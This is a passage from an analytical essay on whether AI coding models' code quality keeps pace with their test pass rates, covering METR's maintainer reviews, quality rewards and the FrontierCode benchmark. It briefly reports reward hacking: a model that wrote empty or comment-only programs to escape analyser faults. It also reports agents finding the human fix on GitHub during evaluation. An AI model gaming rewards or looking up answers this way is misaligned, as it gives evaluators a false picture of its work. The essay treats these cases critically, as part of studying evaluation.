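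Kadam repeated the idea on two much larger models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with a reward based on both passing tests and having no analyser findings. The table gives results for the 31-billion-parameter model. "Best of four" means that the model wrote four solutions, and a program discarded those that failed the example tests and picked the one with the fewest serious findings. The methods in the other rows, except the single attempt, could call the model up to four times.

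| Method | Faults per 1,000 lines | LLM judge's score (1–5) | New contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 27.7% |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 24.6 | 4.21 | 26.2% |
| Separate reviewer, then revision | 23.1 | 4.16 | 28.8% |
| Analyser's findings, then revision | 10.2 | 3.94 | 28.5% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 29.1% |
| Quality-trained model, best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 28.1% |

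When the trained and untrained models both used best of four, training removed a third of the remaining faults but barely changed the judge's score. Across both Gemma models, human raters scored the trained versions only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error of about 0.26. The raters, Kadam and a colleague, didn't know which method had produced which code. Robeyns and Aitchison got a more encouraging result, but they used much weaker models and didn't select the cleanest of several attempts from their control model. A reward may help a lot with obvious faults and much less once those are gone.

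The effect on correctness depends on the test. On HumanEval+, an old set of short programming problems, the 31-billion-parameter model's score fell from 96.1% to 88.3%, while the other Gemma model's rose from 89.2% to 92.9%. Neither model's score changed clearly on the new contests. Kadam suspects that the models had seen HumanEval+ problems in pretraining, so the fall may not mean that training made the larger model worse at programming.

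A model can easily game rewards for quality if nothing else restrains it. Kadam describes an earlier project, REAL, in which a model rewarded only for quality learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, because an analyser finds no faults in them. Developers can prevent this by making working code a condition of the reward. *PrismaCoder* (2026) does something like this for programs that produce images. Its judge scores each attempt against rubrics, and the scores go into the same advantage formula, but a program that fails to run or display gets zero.

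An LLM judge can assess things that an analyser can't, though studies differ on how closely judges' scores match those of human reviewers. Judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, so a model could learn to raise its score by writing more. Kadam found no study of code that controlled for length, and lists reward models for every kind of quality among the least-studied parts of the field.

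Studies that use judges or rubrics often measure their success with tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that adding a model's judgement to the training reward raised a SWE-bench Verified score by three points compared with using a reward from tests alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic on 24 features of how agents behave when they work with people. They propose it as a training reward, but their main result is that it picked better SWE-bench attempts than random choice.

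*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) has an agent study the repository and write a rubric for each issue, which a judge then uses to score patches. According to Scale Labs, the research group behind it, choosing among 16 attempts this way beat every other method tested by at least 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. The rubric scores also closely matched the hidden test results, with a working patch scoring higher than a broken one about 89% of the time. But a judge that always agreed with the tests would add nothing to them as a reward for quality. The rubric is useful when it leads the judge to mark down a patch that passes the tests, for example for unnecessary edits, and test scores can't show whether that lower mark was justified.

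At least one company has used such rewards to train a product, so not every coding model since late 2025 has learned from tests alone. Teo and colleagues trained SWE-1.5 using tests, rubrics for code quality, and an agent that tries out the finished software in a web browser. They also had experts look for ways to cheat the graders, then fixed the gaps the experts found. They described the training as small in scale and expected larger effects on code quality in later models, but gave no figure for the improvement in this one.

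### Review and revision without training

Developers could also try giving agents a substitute for tests while they work, by having a model review the code and then revise it. Kadam tested this on four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the results for Gemma in the table above are fairly typical. When a model criticised its own code, the revised version had slightly fewer faults than a single attempt. But best of four, with the same budget, left four or five fewer faults per thousand lines than self-criticism on every model. A separate reviewer with its own rubric did a little better than self-criticism but still didn't beat best of four overall.

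Feeding the analyser's findings back to each of the four models removed more than 60% of the faults in its code. However, the LLM judge preferred the best-of-four code every time. The models fixed what the analyser could detect, but the code did not become correspondingly easier to read. This fits Greenblatt's view that an agent can do a great deal with a reliable check but much less when it relies on its own opinion. Kadam reviews a security study with a similar result. Combining several models with an automatic security checker improved secure code generation by up to 47.3% over a single model, while having models discuss the code among themselves improved it by 8.9% to 22.3%.

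Revision can also make code worse. On DeepSWE, a set of larger repository tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of them in a single attempt, 68.5% after criticising its own work and 66.2% after revising in response to the analyser. The other three models showed no clear change.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to these loops, because they often stopped early and used only about 60% of their allowed calls. Most of the quality measurements also come from short programs, where a reviewer has little design to criticise. Unlike in ordinary code review, no person took part in any of the loops. METR warns that benchmark scores may exaggerate how useful agents are without more human feedback or better ways of drawing out their abilities, and it does not consider its results proof of a fundamental limit. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of advice from a person each day would help agents a lot on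 large projects, since many of their mistakes are obvious to someone who barely knows the code. However, he has found that agents aren't especially good at using the advice.

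## Maintainers' reviews of code that passes the tests

The most direct way to measure the level gap is to have people review patches that a program has already graded. METR did this in August 2025 with its own staff as reviewers, and again in March 2026 with maintainers of the patched projects. Both studies found a large level gap. In the 2026 study, METR also tried to measure the trend gap, but the result depends heavily on the choice of models, projects and units.

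### Fifteen patches, none of them mergeable

The 2025 study used 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about eight million lines of code, and three came from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. METR had already used these issues in its trial of how AI tools affect experienced developers' speed, so it knew how long each one had taken a person. The times ranged from 20 minutes to four hours and averaged 1.3 hours.

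An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, attempted the issues without seeing the tests. It passed all of the original author's tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval: ±19 percentage points). In several runs the agent found the human's pull request on GitHub, and the researchers excluded those runs.

They then picked one run at random for each of the 18 issues and reviewed 15 of those runs by hand, leaving out three for lack of time. They checked the 15 patches for the five faults in METR's rubric and considered none mergeable, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows their percentages as counts.

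| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, style or data types | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problem | 7 | 2 |

Apart from faults in the core function, patches that passed the tests had about as many faults as patches that failed them, but four patches are too few to rule out a real difference. All 15 patches had at least three of the five faults, so none would have become mergeable if the reviewers had ignored missing tests.

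The reviewers also estimated how long a person would need to make each patch mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 patches and 26 minutes for the four that had passed, with a minimum of 15 minutes. The original maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average, so finishing a passing patch would take about a third as long. METR considers these estimates very rough, and they don't come from the people who wrote the original fixes. Even so, they suggest that the merge rate of zero understates how useful the agent was.

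One of the passing patches was for an issue in stdlib-js about adding a function to cut a piece out of a string. The function must not split a grapheme cluster, which is a single visible character that the computer may store as several codes, such as an emoji with a skin tone. The agent's function passed the original author's 26 tests, and the reviewers thought it worked as well as the human one. But the agent wrote its own code to count grapheme clusters, although stdlib-js already had a function that did this. It also added unnecessary input type checks. The patch had faults in its tests, documentation and formatting too, and the reviewers thought it would take 15 minutes to fix.

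A patch for the hypothesis library failed two tests because it ignored custom settings that a user might have registered. The reviewers thought it would take 20 minutes to fix. A pass rate counts this patch as a failure and the other as a success, although a maintainer would have needed nearly the same time to finish either one.

Zero out of 15 is consistent with a true merge rate as high as about 22%, the upper end of the 95% interval. The evidence on patches that passed the tests is weaker because there were only four. If half of all such patches were mergeable, reviewers would still reject all four one time in 16. Both projects also have very strict standards for documentation and style, which many software projects don't need.

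Some of the faults may have come from the agent's instructions. METR told the agent to run the project's linter if it had one, yet 11 of the 15 patches had faults in formatting, style or data types. METR did not ask for documentation, and 11 of the 13 patches that needed it had inadequate documentation. A better prompt might well fix the documentation, but there is less reason to think it would fix the formatting. METR spent only a few hours on the instructions and used a basic agent, and it thinks prompts with good examples from each project could narrow the gap.

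### Four maintainers and five models

For the 2026 study, METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a program that produces documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The human fixes for these issues changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the 2025 study, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

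The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Epoch AI had produced the patches in its own runs of the benchmark, before it upgraded its software in February 2026.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood when the issue was open. They accepted a patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection and rated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable. They knew that some patches came from people and some from models but were not told which, though they may sometimes have guessed. Several models had attempted each issue, so seeing the same problem repeatedly could have made a maintainer harsher or more lenient. The researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

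The review favored the models in two ways. The maintainers ignored missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any, and the researchers removed stray debugging files from the patches. The review was also unrealistic, because the maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally rely on.

The study assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and a good patch had failed the tests on only one issue. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changes the results. But the 31 patches weren't a random sample, and OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common than this check found, so the study may slightly underestimate the models' merge rates.

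### Why the scores are divided by 68%

Some reviewers would reject a patch that others would accept. To measure this inconsistency, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close.

The study therefore reports each model's merge rate as a share of the human one:

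normalised merge rate = J / 0.68

A raw merge rate J of 34% becomes 50% after normalisation. The pass rate T stays the same because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, about 56% of the models' patches passed the tests and maintainers would have accepted about 21%, a raw gap of 34.9 percentage points. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 31%, which reduces the gap to about 25 points. The published adjusted gap, calculated from unrounded data, is 24.2 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2.7 points.

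The same averages explain the study's best-known finding, that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. They accepted about 37% of the passing patches (21 out of every 56), a little over half the 68% acceptance rate for human-written patches. Without normalising to that human rate, the finding would be that they rejected nearly two-thirds.

Normalising is reasonable, but its assumptions could be wrong in either direction. If the maintainers recognised some human patches as ones their project had merged, the 68% is too high and the models' normalised scores are too low. If the maintainers also accepted some bad patches by mistake, dividing by 0.68 makes the models' normalised scores too high. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the published standard errors leave out this uncertainty. The level gap would be about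 17 points with a baseline of 54% and about 30 with a baseline of 80%, so it is large under any plausible baseline.

### Reasons for the rejections

The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups: poor code quality, damage to other code in the project, and failure of the core function. Only the first is clearly a matter of judgment. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that basic functional errors caused a meaningful share of the rejections. Part of the 24.2-point gap therefore comes from bugs the tests missed.

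Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found core faults in more of its passing patches. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its patches passed the tests and were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models released around the same time.

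These changes make it hard to measure progress by the merge rate. A model can improve a good deal without getting more patches merged if code that used to be broken now works but is messy. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, judged quality seems to have improved more than verifiable ability, since the number of issues on which the model passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63.

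### Fifty minutes by tests, eight by maintainers

METR also used the two sets of results to calculate two time horizons for each model. SWE-bench Verified gives a range for how long each task would take a person, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and the study used the geometric mean of that range. The table shows each model's 50% horizons and the number of the 95 issues on which it passed the tests.

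| Model | Issues passed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 (32%) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 (54%) | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 (63%) | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 61 (64%) | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 (66%) | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

A label on the study's chart gives the average difference between the horizons as 27.5 hours. The unit must be a mistake, because the differences in the table average about 27 minutes.

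The horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judged by maintainers is consistent with the 2025 result, because a model whose code satisfies maintainers half the time on six-minute tasks would rarely satisfy them on tasks that take over an hour.

But the judged horizons are less precise than they look. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, groups the 500 tasks by how long they take people: 194 take under 15 minutes, 261 take between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 take between one and four hours, and three take over four hours. The data therefore don't distinguish a 2-minute task from a 10-minute one. Every judged horizon is under 15 minutes, so it depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. It is safe to conclude that the judged horizons are several times shorter than the test-based ones, but the exact ratios in the table are unreliable.

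The time horizons are even weaker evidence about the trend. In the roughly 15 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test-based horizon grew about twelvefold and the horizon based on maintainers' judgments grew fourfold. This difference depends heavily on the last model in the series. If the series had ended with GPT-5, the judged horizon would not have grown at all. In METR's fits, the test-based doubling time is 9.8 months shorter than the judged one, but the 95% interval runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer, a range METR itself finds hard to take seriously.

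### One attempt and no feedback

The study compared first drafts from the models with finished human patches. The models never received the maintainers' comments, whereas the human patches had been through review before the projects merged them. METR thinks better prompting and better agent software could probably solve many of the remaining quality problems. It suggests that a future study could compare how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

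Even with these caveats, the level gap is good evidence that a 60% pass rate doesn't mean a maintainer could merge 60% of a model's patches as they stand. It is much weaker evidence about how good the patches would be after a round of review comments, because the study didn't test that.

### Is the gap widening?

In the main analysis, the normalised merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate. The standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points. METR calls this only weak evidence that quality, as judged by maintainers, is improving more slowly, and other versions of the analysis also give reason for caution. In the table, a positive trend gap means the pass rate rose faster.

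| Version of the analysis | Level gap (points) | Trend gap (points a year) | Standard error of trend gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, normalised | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All models, raw | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| All models, raw, counting patches rated over 80% of the way to mergeable | 23.8 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Leading models only, normalised | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, normalised | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
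| Sphinx only, normalised | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, normalised | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The level gap is at least 18 points in every row, while the trend gap ranges from 24 points a year to minus 12.

The first two rows reveal how fast each score was rising. Suppose the pass rate rises by a points a year and the raw merge rate by b. Then:

a − b = 15.5

a − b / 0.68 = 9.6

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b / 0.68 − b = 5.9, so b, the yearly rise in the raw merge rate, is about 12.5 points, and a, the yearly rise in the pass rate, is about 28. After normalisation, the merge rate was rising by about 18 points a year. Maintainers' acceptance was therefore improving quickly, even if test scores were improving faster.

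The "leading models" version keeps only models that were the best on SWE-bench Verified when they came out, which excludes GPT-5. GPT-5 strongly affects the trend because it came late in the series, did well on the tests and wrote code that maintainers disliked. Without it, the estimated trend gap falls by more than half and the interval runs from about −20 to 28 points a year. Leaving it out may make sense for someone interested in the best available coding model, but someone interested in how developers' training choices affect quality would want to include it.

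The results also differ across the three projects. In scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate, though the difference could be chance. But the estimates for scikit-learn and Sphinx are 33.5 points apart, with a standard error of about 13, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why they differ. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to separate the project's effect from the reviewer's tastes. The standard error of 5.5 in the main analysis covers chance variation in these patches from these projects, but not how much the result might change with a fourth project or another reviewer.

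### Points and log-odds

The choice of scale also affects the trend gap. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 50% to 70% while its merge rate rises from 20% to 35%. The pass rate gains 20 points and the merge rate 15, so the gap in points widens. But a gain in points doesn't represent the same improvement at every starting level. A small improvement in the model adds more points when a score is near 50% than when it is low, because more of the tasks are close to the limit of what the model can do.

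Log-odds allow for this. If p is the success rate, the odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 50% | 70% | 20 | 0.85 |
| Maintainers would merge | 20% | 35% | 15 | 0.77 |

The two gains are nearly the same in log-odds. If the merge rate had also gained 0.85, it would still have risen only 17 points, to about 37%.

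Log-odds also fit naturally with time horizons. METR's formula for the chance of success on a task of length t, given a horizon h, can be rearranged as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t)

Each doubling of h therefore adds the same amount, β × ln 2, to the log-odds of success on a task of any length. The same doubling adds many percentage points to a score near 50% and few to a score near 0% or 100%. Two horizons could double at the same rate, with the same β, while the gap between their scores in percentage points widens because one score started near 50% and the other started low.

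In the maintainer study, how the growth of the merge rate compares with that of the pass rate depends on the scale used. The average pass rate was about 56% and the average raw merge rate about 21%. The merge rate rose by 12.5 percentage points a year and the pass rate by 28, so the merge rate rose 45% as fast. Dividing each yearly gain by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate, converts it roughly into log-odds and gives about 0.76 a year for merging and 1.14 for passing. On that scale, the merge rate improved about two-thirds as fast, or three-quarters as fast after normalisation. Relative to its average, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate, by about 60% a year compared with 50%.

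Percentage points are the sensible unit for estimating how many more patches maintainers will reject next year. Log-odds are probably better for judging whether the underlying skills are improving at different rates, and the evidence for a gap between the trends is weaker in log-odds than in the headline figure.

### A claim that the models stopped improving

The Entropic Thoughts post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further than METR. It ignores the test scores and considers only whether merge rates are rising, comparing a straight upward line with a step function (one jump in late 2024 and no change afterwards) and a constant.

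The author compared them using leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the line or constant to four of the models, predicts the fifth model's merge rate, and repeats this until each model has been left out once. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

| Pattern | Brier score | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight upward line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
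| One step, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The author concluded that language models had not got better at programming for over a year.

The scores can't support that conclusion. The typical errors differ by less than one and a half points, and each comes from only five predictions. The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage to a constant in this case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model in the study, and the other four came out within about seven months of each other. When the method leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it has to extend the line backwards from four closely spaced points, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. Taken literally, the constant's better score would mean there had been no improvement since mid-2024, which contradicts the author's view that there may have been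 a jump late that year.

The merge rates are also too noisy to show a plateau over only seven months of model releases. With 95 issues, a normalised merge rate near the average has a standard error of about six points. If the true rate were rising by 18 points a year, it would gain about 11 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The difference between those two scores has a standard error of about eight points, so steady progress could easily look flat.

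A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* also noted that the study mixes Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models with its larger Opus models, and said that a series of only flagship models might show a clearer trend. The same commenter thought that quality had jumped noticeably with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came too late for the study. In a postscript, the author acknowledges similar claims about newer models but points out that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. That is a fair reply, but it is a reason to be unsure about the trend, not to think that progress had stopped.

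The gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate appears for all five models and in every project, which is enough to establish that it exists. But five models are too few to show whether the gap is widening or constant, or whether the merge rate improved steadily or jumped once and then levelled off.

### Nobody has repeated the study with newer models

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR published the study on its *Notes* web page, which lists work up to November 2026 but no repeat of it. No other group appears to have published a comparable review of newer models' patches, in which maintainers didn't know who wrote each patch and human patches served as a baseline.

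Repeating the same study would not settle whether quality as judged by maintainers is catching up with test pass rates. According to Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 passes the tests on 98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that take people less than 15 minutes and 97% of those that take 15 minutes to an hour. These rates have little room to rise, so a narrower gap in percentage points would be poor evidence that judged quality was catching up. The high rates may also be partly due to the model having memorized the original fixes. A useful repeat would need new and harder tasks, more projects and at least two reviewers per project.

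Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that early AI-written fixes were often wrong or treated only the symptoms of a bug, but that over the last year they have mostly landed "in the right ballpark". His impression is some evidence that maintainers' opinions of AI-written code have improved since METR's study. However, contributors choose which patches to submit and can revise them first, so better contributors or better habits could explain part of the change.

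Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* is the closest thing to a larger repeat, though it takes a different approach. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the projects they maintain and defined what "mergeable" means in each. The benchmark grades new models against those written criteria, so maintainers don't have to review every patch.

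## Benchmarks that score quality, documentation and security

FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, grades patches against maintainers' written criteria. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and each task took its author more than 40 hours to create.

A model receives a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's general rules on testing and style. It has to infer the maintainer's other requirements from the existing code, as a human contributor would.

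### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Software checks each patch in several ways.

1. It runs tests of the patch's behaviour. A language model can first edit the tests to fit a solution that differs only superficially, for example in the name of a function.
2. It runs the project's build, its style checks and commands that show whether existing features still work.
3. It checks the patch's scope, meaning which files the agent changed and how many lines it added. An LLM judge can also check that the edits stay inside a particular function.
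4. It runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail.
5. An LLM judge compares the patch with written instructions about readability, design and the project's conventions.

The first check would help with tasks like the pylint one, whose tests required a function name that wasn't in the issue. But an edit to the tests could also hide a real fault.

The fourth check catches useless tests. In the kernS example, a test that only checked whether kernS exists would pass both before and after the fix, so it couldn't catch the bug. The check is weaker for new features because any test that calls a new function will fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test is otherwise useless.

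Each criterion has a weight, and some are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the total weight of the criteria it meets. The table shows two patches for an invented task.

| Criterion | Weight | Blocker? | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 40 | Yes | Pass | Pass |
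| Changes only the necessary files | 20 | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| New tests fail on the unfixed code | 20 | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Readable | 10 | No | Fail | Pass |
| Correct data types | 10 | No | Pass | Pass |
| **Score** | | | **90%** | **0%** |

Cognition runs each model five times on every task and averages the results. If the five attempts at a task score 90%, 0%, 100%, 0% and 90%, the model's score for that task is 56% and its pass rate is 60%. Cognition repeats this at every available setting for how long the model reasons, and publishes the best result.

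On two other coding benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse at its highest reasoning setting than at its second-highest. In The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, FrontierCode developer Cheng-Yuan Lee says such a drop is expected when a benchmark grades more than correctness. A model that works longer has more chances to make unwanted changes.

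One of Cognition's published tasks has a blocker that ordinary tests would miss. The task is to add a function, LOG_WARNING, that handles every warning a C++ program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote patches that sent the first line of a long warning through LOG_WARNING and the other lines straight to the program's standard error stream. LOG_WARNING currently writes to the same stream, so users see the same message either way. But if a developer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had classed incorrect use of LOG_WARNING in long warnings as a blocker, so these patches scored zero.

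### Most of the lost points come from blockers

FrontierCode reports scores on its 50 hardest tasks (Diamond), its 100 hardest (Main) and all 150 (Extended). At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37%.

It would be easy to read a score of 13.4% as a sign that the code is nearly always ugly. The pass rates suggest otherwise. Digital Applied (2026), citing a report on Claude Fable 5 by its developer, Anthropic, gives these figures for Diamond:

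| Model | Pass rate | Score | Average score of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30.2% | 29.3% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.5% | 13.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.4% | 5.7% | 89% |

The last column is the score divided by the pass rate. Fable 5 lost 70.7 points, all but 0.9 of them from patches that failed a blocker. The easier tasks give a similar result. Cognition reported a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 on Extended, so the average passing patch scored about 93%.

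Part of this follows from the scoring, since a passing patch already has full credit for every blocker. If the non-blockers carry 20% of the weight, Fable 5's passing patches still missed about 15% of them. But faults a maintainer would tolerate, such as slightly awkward style, hardly affect the result.

Blockers include both judged faults, like the misuse of LOG_WARNING, and plain bugs. Cognition's launch post doesn't give the number of patches that failed only because of judged faults. A FrontierCode score therefore measures mergeability, like METR's merge rate, and subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the level gap. Calculating that gap also requires the share of the same patches that pass the behavioural tests.

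### Comparing FrontierCode with test scores

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Fable 5 twelve days later. It reported both models' scores on the launch version of FrontierCode and on two benchmarks graded only by tests, and R&D World (2026) collected them. The last column converts the gains into log-odds, treating the Main score as if it were a pass rate.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
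|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | 10.8 | 0.58 |
| FrontierCode Main, score | 34.3% | 46.3% | 12.0 | 0.50 |
| FrontierCode Diamond, pass rate | 14.5% | 30.2% | 15.7 | 0.94 |

The gains on FrontierCode are larger in points and about the same in log-odds. If training improved only what tests can check, Fable 5 should have gained much less on FrontierCode. This is evidence against a large trend gap, but it comes from one pair of models from one company. Fable 5 belongs to a separate line of models, so the comparison is between a stronger and a weaker model of nearly the same age. Because FrontierCode also checks for bugs, Fable 5 could have gained a lot there by writing more code that works.

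The best score on FrontierCode Main rose from 34.3% for Opus 4.8 to 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 about four months later, or about five points a month. The leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose by about seven points a month over the eight months that OpenAI reported. In log-odds, the FrontierCode score rose about two-thirds as fast as the SWE-bench Pro pass rate. In METR's data, merge rates rose more slowly than pass rates by a similar ratio, but this may be a coincidence, since the periods and tasks differ.

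The scoring also changed partway through. Opus 5.5's score comes from version 1.1, which gives zero to runs that consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. If such lookups raised some launch scores, the true rise was larger than 20 points. Other changes between versions could have made the rise look larger than it was.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. With 100 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is between about two and five points, depending on how often a model's five attempts at a task have the same result. GPT-6 Astra's 53.3% on version 1.1 is therefore practically the same as Opus 5.5's 54.6%.

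### The company behind the benchmark

Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own coding models. A benchmark that shows ordinary models falling short of professional standards could help it sell Devin. Cognition also helped decide which criteria the tasks should have and reviewed every task.

To make the benchmark's scoring fair, each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then tried to write a good solution that the criteria would wrongly reject. Devin looked for further ways to cheat. Each task also had four solutions of different quality, written to check that the scores separated them.

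Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid the training-data contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Developers can still optimize for the benchmark without seeing the tasks, because Cognition has published the kinds of criteria it uses and has offered to evaluate any developer's model. A developer could reward the same things in training and see whether the score rises. That would be good for users if the criteria covered everything maintainers care about, but otherwise scores could rise faster than quality.

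Models also run in different *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex and Devin among those used for FrontierCode. The choice of harness can affect scores considerably. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test-based benchmark, Bind AI lists GPT-5.5 at 78.2%, while R&D World lists it at 83.4% with Codex, OpenAI's harness.

FrontierCode's launch post reports no score for human contributors, so nobody can tell how much of Opus 5.5's 45-point shortfall from 100% is a shortfall compared with people. A skilled human contributor might also score well below 100%. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged, and FrontierCode's criteria might be stricter still. In 60% of the original tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Some of these differences may exist because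 maintainers built tasks out of several pull requests, but others correct faults in the merged code.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

FrontierCode uses language models to judge code quality, check some kinds of scope and adapt tests. Its results depend on how often those models reach the verdict the maintainer would have.

The launch post doesn't give that figure. Cognition claims that the benchmark's rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Elsewhere in the post, the 81% refers to all misclassified patches, including good ones that fail, and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks". Both claims are about the benchmark as a whole, so most of the improvement could come from better tests, with the judges no more reliable than usual.

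An agreement figure would also need careful reading. Suppose maintainers reject 80 of 100 patches. A judge that rejects everything agrees with them 80% of the time and is useless. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. The judge that rejects everything has a = 0.8 and c = 0.8, so κ is zero. A judge that rejects 80 patches and agrees with the maintainers on 84 has a = 0.84 and c = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Its agreement rate is only four percentage points higher, but its κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

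People don't agree perfectly either, so a judge that copied one maintainer exactly would still disagree with another.

A judge's errors distort scores most when they involve blockers. If a task has four judged blockers and the judge wrongly fails a perfect patch on each of them 5% of the time, that patch scores zero in about 19% of runs (1 − 0.95⁴). Averaging over five runs reduces noise but not this bias. If the judge makes the same mistakes for every model, comparisons between models will still be roughly right, but the scores will be too low.

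LLM judges can also be biased towards the style of one developer's models, and the trend would then depend on which models the bias helped. The best way to check for this would be to repeat METR's blind review on a sample of FrontierCode patches. If the benchmark agreed with maintainers about as often as two maintainers agree with each other, its scores could replace much of the reviewing.

### How pass/fail scoring hides progress

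Because of FrontierCode's blockers, a model can improve a lot while its score barely moves. Merge rates can also barely move as models improve, and someone who tries each new model and finds the result unusable can wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

In 2026, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write a program reproducing an experiment from the 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*. Each model had three attempts. The program must first train a small image-recognition network to identify handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to this network, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Each player chooses its moves by simulating how the game might continue.

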